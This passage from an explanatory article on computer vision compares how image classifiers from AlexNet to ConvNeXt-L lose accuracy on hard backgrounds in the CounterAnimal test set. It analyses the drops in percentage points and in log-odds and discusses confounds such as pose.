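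They also decided against using a generative model to blend objects into scenes, because it sometimes added fish to the sea or insects to flowers. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), however, describes ImageNet-D, a test set made with a generative model, as more realistic than cut-and-paste images. Generated images may have no visible edges around the object, but the maker of the test has less control over what else appears in them.

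### Unedited photographs

Using unedited photographs is the surest way to exclude pasting effects. ObjectNet, a test set Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, shows everyday objects against unusual backgrounds, and networks do much worse on it than on ImageNet. But as Xiao and colleagues note, its objects also appear in unfamiliar orientations, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of backgrounds alone.

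Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal that deals more directly with backgrounds. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds. They then compared a CLIP model's accuracy on each animal across different backgrounds. If accuracy varied by more than 5 points, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "hard" group. Polar bears, for example, are easy on snow and hard on grass. CounterAnimal covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

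The table shows ten of the 15 supervised ImageNet models tested, ordered by accuracy on the easy group. The last column is recalculated.

| Network | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 | 0.82 |
| VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 74.4% | 56.1% | 18.3 | 0.82 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.7% | 16.1 | 0.78 |
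| ResNet-34 | 78.3% | 61.0% | 17.3 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 68.2% | 13.6 | 0.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 88.3% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 0.62 |

The drop shrinks from 20.3 points for AlexNet to 7.7 for ConvNeXt-L. Pasting can't explain this trend, because nobody cut out, resized or moved anything in these photographs.

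Higher accuracy explains most of the 12.7-point improvement from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-L. The drop in log-odds stays between 0.77 and 0.84 from AlexNet to ResNet-50, as the second view predicts, and shrinks only among the stronger networks. If ConvNeXt-L had the same drop in log-odds as AlexNet, it would lose 10.9 points. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 9.4 points of the improvement, and something else accounts for the other 3.2. ConvNeXt-L had a similar result on ImageNet-BG with pasted objects, so its advantage there probably isn't just an ability to cope with rough edges.

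Unedited photographs also have a drawback, because the animal may change along with the background. The easy background for vultures is the sky and the hard one is a tree, so the test may be comparing birds in flight with birds at rest. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from pose, distance or lighting rather than the background.

The easy and hard groups also reflect a CLIP model's weaknesses, which may differ from those of ImageNet classifiers. To check this, the team chose new groups using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The drops were larger, but the pattern was much the same. Accuracy fell by 27.4 points for AlexNet and 12.7 for ConvNeXt-L, or by 1.14 and 0.96 in log-odds.
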